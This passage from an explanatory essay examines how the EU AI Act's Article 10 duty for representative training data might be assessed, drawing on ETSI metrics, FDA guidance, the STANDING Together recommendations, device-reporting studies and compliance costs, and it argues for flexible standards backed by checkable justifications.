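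The label check covers less than 0.5% of the people in the Adult data, and only the cases where the right answer is obvious. ETSI accepts that nobody can calculate the accuracy of such data without an outside source for people's true incomes.

ETSI states that assessing data quality is not mechanical and depends on context, and it recommends further work to turn its metric definitions into a formal specification. But Markovic (2026), in *18 ways to check whether data can be trusted for AI*, reports that the group behind the metrics has also built a tool that scores any dataset against all 18. A buyer who saw "coverage: 100%" in its output could easily take it as proof that the data represents everyone.

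### What health guidance asks for

Health bodies have mostly asked for evidence and explanation instead of setting fixed thresholds. In its January 2025 draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks developers to explain how their data represents the patients a device is meant for, and to report how well the device works for relevant subgroups. Such guidance is not binding, but the FDA can ask a developer for more evidence before clearing a device for sale.

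The STANDING Together recommendations, published by Alderman, Palmer and colleagues in *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* (2024), concentrate on disclosure. More than 350 people from 58 countries contributed to them. Some of the 29 recommendations are for dataset creators, who should describe who is in the data, who is missing and any known biases. Others are for developers, who should identify groups at risk of harm in advance and report performance for each. The triage data could meet the first set with only 4% of scans from over-80s, if its documentation included that figure. The health authority would then have to decide whether to accept the gap.

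Device makers have often disclosed very little about the people in their studies. Muralidharan, Adewale and colleagues (2024), in *A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices*, examined public summaries for 692 devices approved from 1995 to 2023. Only 3.6% reported race or ethnicity, 81.6% did not report age, and fewer than 1% gave any socioeconomic information. A hospital choosing between devices could therefore rarely learn from the summaries which groups each device had been tested on. Companies may have given the FDA details that the summaries leave out, so the figures don't show how many devices went untested on these groups. The review ends before the 2025 draft guidance, so reporting may be better for later devices.

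### Whether the duty can work

Companies have good reason to call Article 10 vague, because two competent auditors could apply different tests from the table above and reach opposite conclusions about the same scans. The European Union itself concluded that, without standards, the high-risk duties would raise costs too much to justify applying them on the original date.

The duty can also be expensive. If a test scan with reliable labels cost $30, as much as a published photograph in Sony's consent-based dataset, 1,500 scans from one group would cost $45,000, and the same number from each of 20 groups would cost $900,000. A hospital already has the scans, so its costs might be lower, but a small company would have to buy access. The 2026 amendment lets smaller firms use a simplified documentation form but does not lower the standard for their data.

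Article 10 requires data to be *sufficiently* representative for a stated purpose. This is a much easier standard to meet than representing a population in every respect, which some critics would rightly say no dataset can do. Even the committee writing the EU's standards had this problem when it surveyed its own participants. Of the 195 who were eligible, 146 replied, and the ETUC newsletter warned that "the dataset's representativeness cannot be fully guaranteed".

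A company that builds a hiring tool on someone else's language model has a more serious difficulty, because it may know almost nothing about the model's training text. The amended Act requires a written agreement in which the supplier specifies the information and technical access the company needs to comply. The Act doesn't settle how much detail about billions of web pages would be enough.

Defenders of a flexible duty can point out that fixed rules would often be wrong. A rule that age groups must match the census would reject a training set with 25% of its scans from over-80s, even though that mix gave the lowest average error in the earlier example. A minimum of 30 scans per age group would accept 800 scans from people fit enough to travel to a city hospital. The same article has to cover X-rays, job applications and police tools, which involve different populations and kinds of error.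 A simple formula can easily miss the problem it is meant to find, as ETSI's coverage score shows.

The flexible approach is therefore better, but only if providers must explain their choices in a form that others can check. The dataset standard could leave the threshold open and still require every provider to name the target population and the reference distribution, justify its choice of groups, and report the number of test cases and the margin of error for each group. An assessor could then reject a poor justification, and two assessors who disagreed would at least have the same figures to work from. The duties in Article 10 have not started, so nobody yet knows how strictly authorities will apply them.

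The health authority does not have to wait until 2028. It could ask for the same information in its contract for the triage model, along with the right to test the model on its own scans before paying for it.
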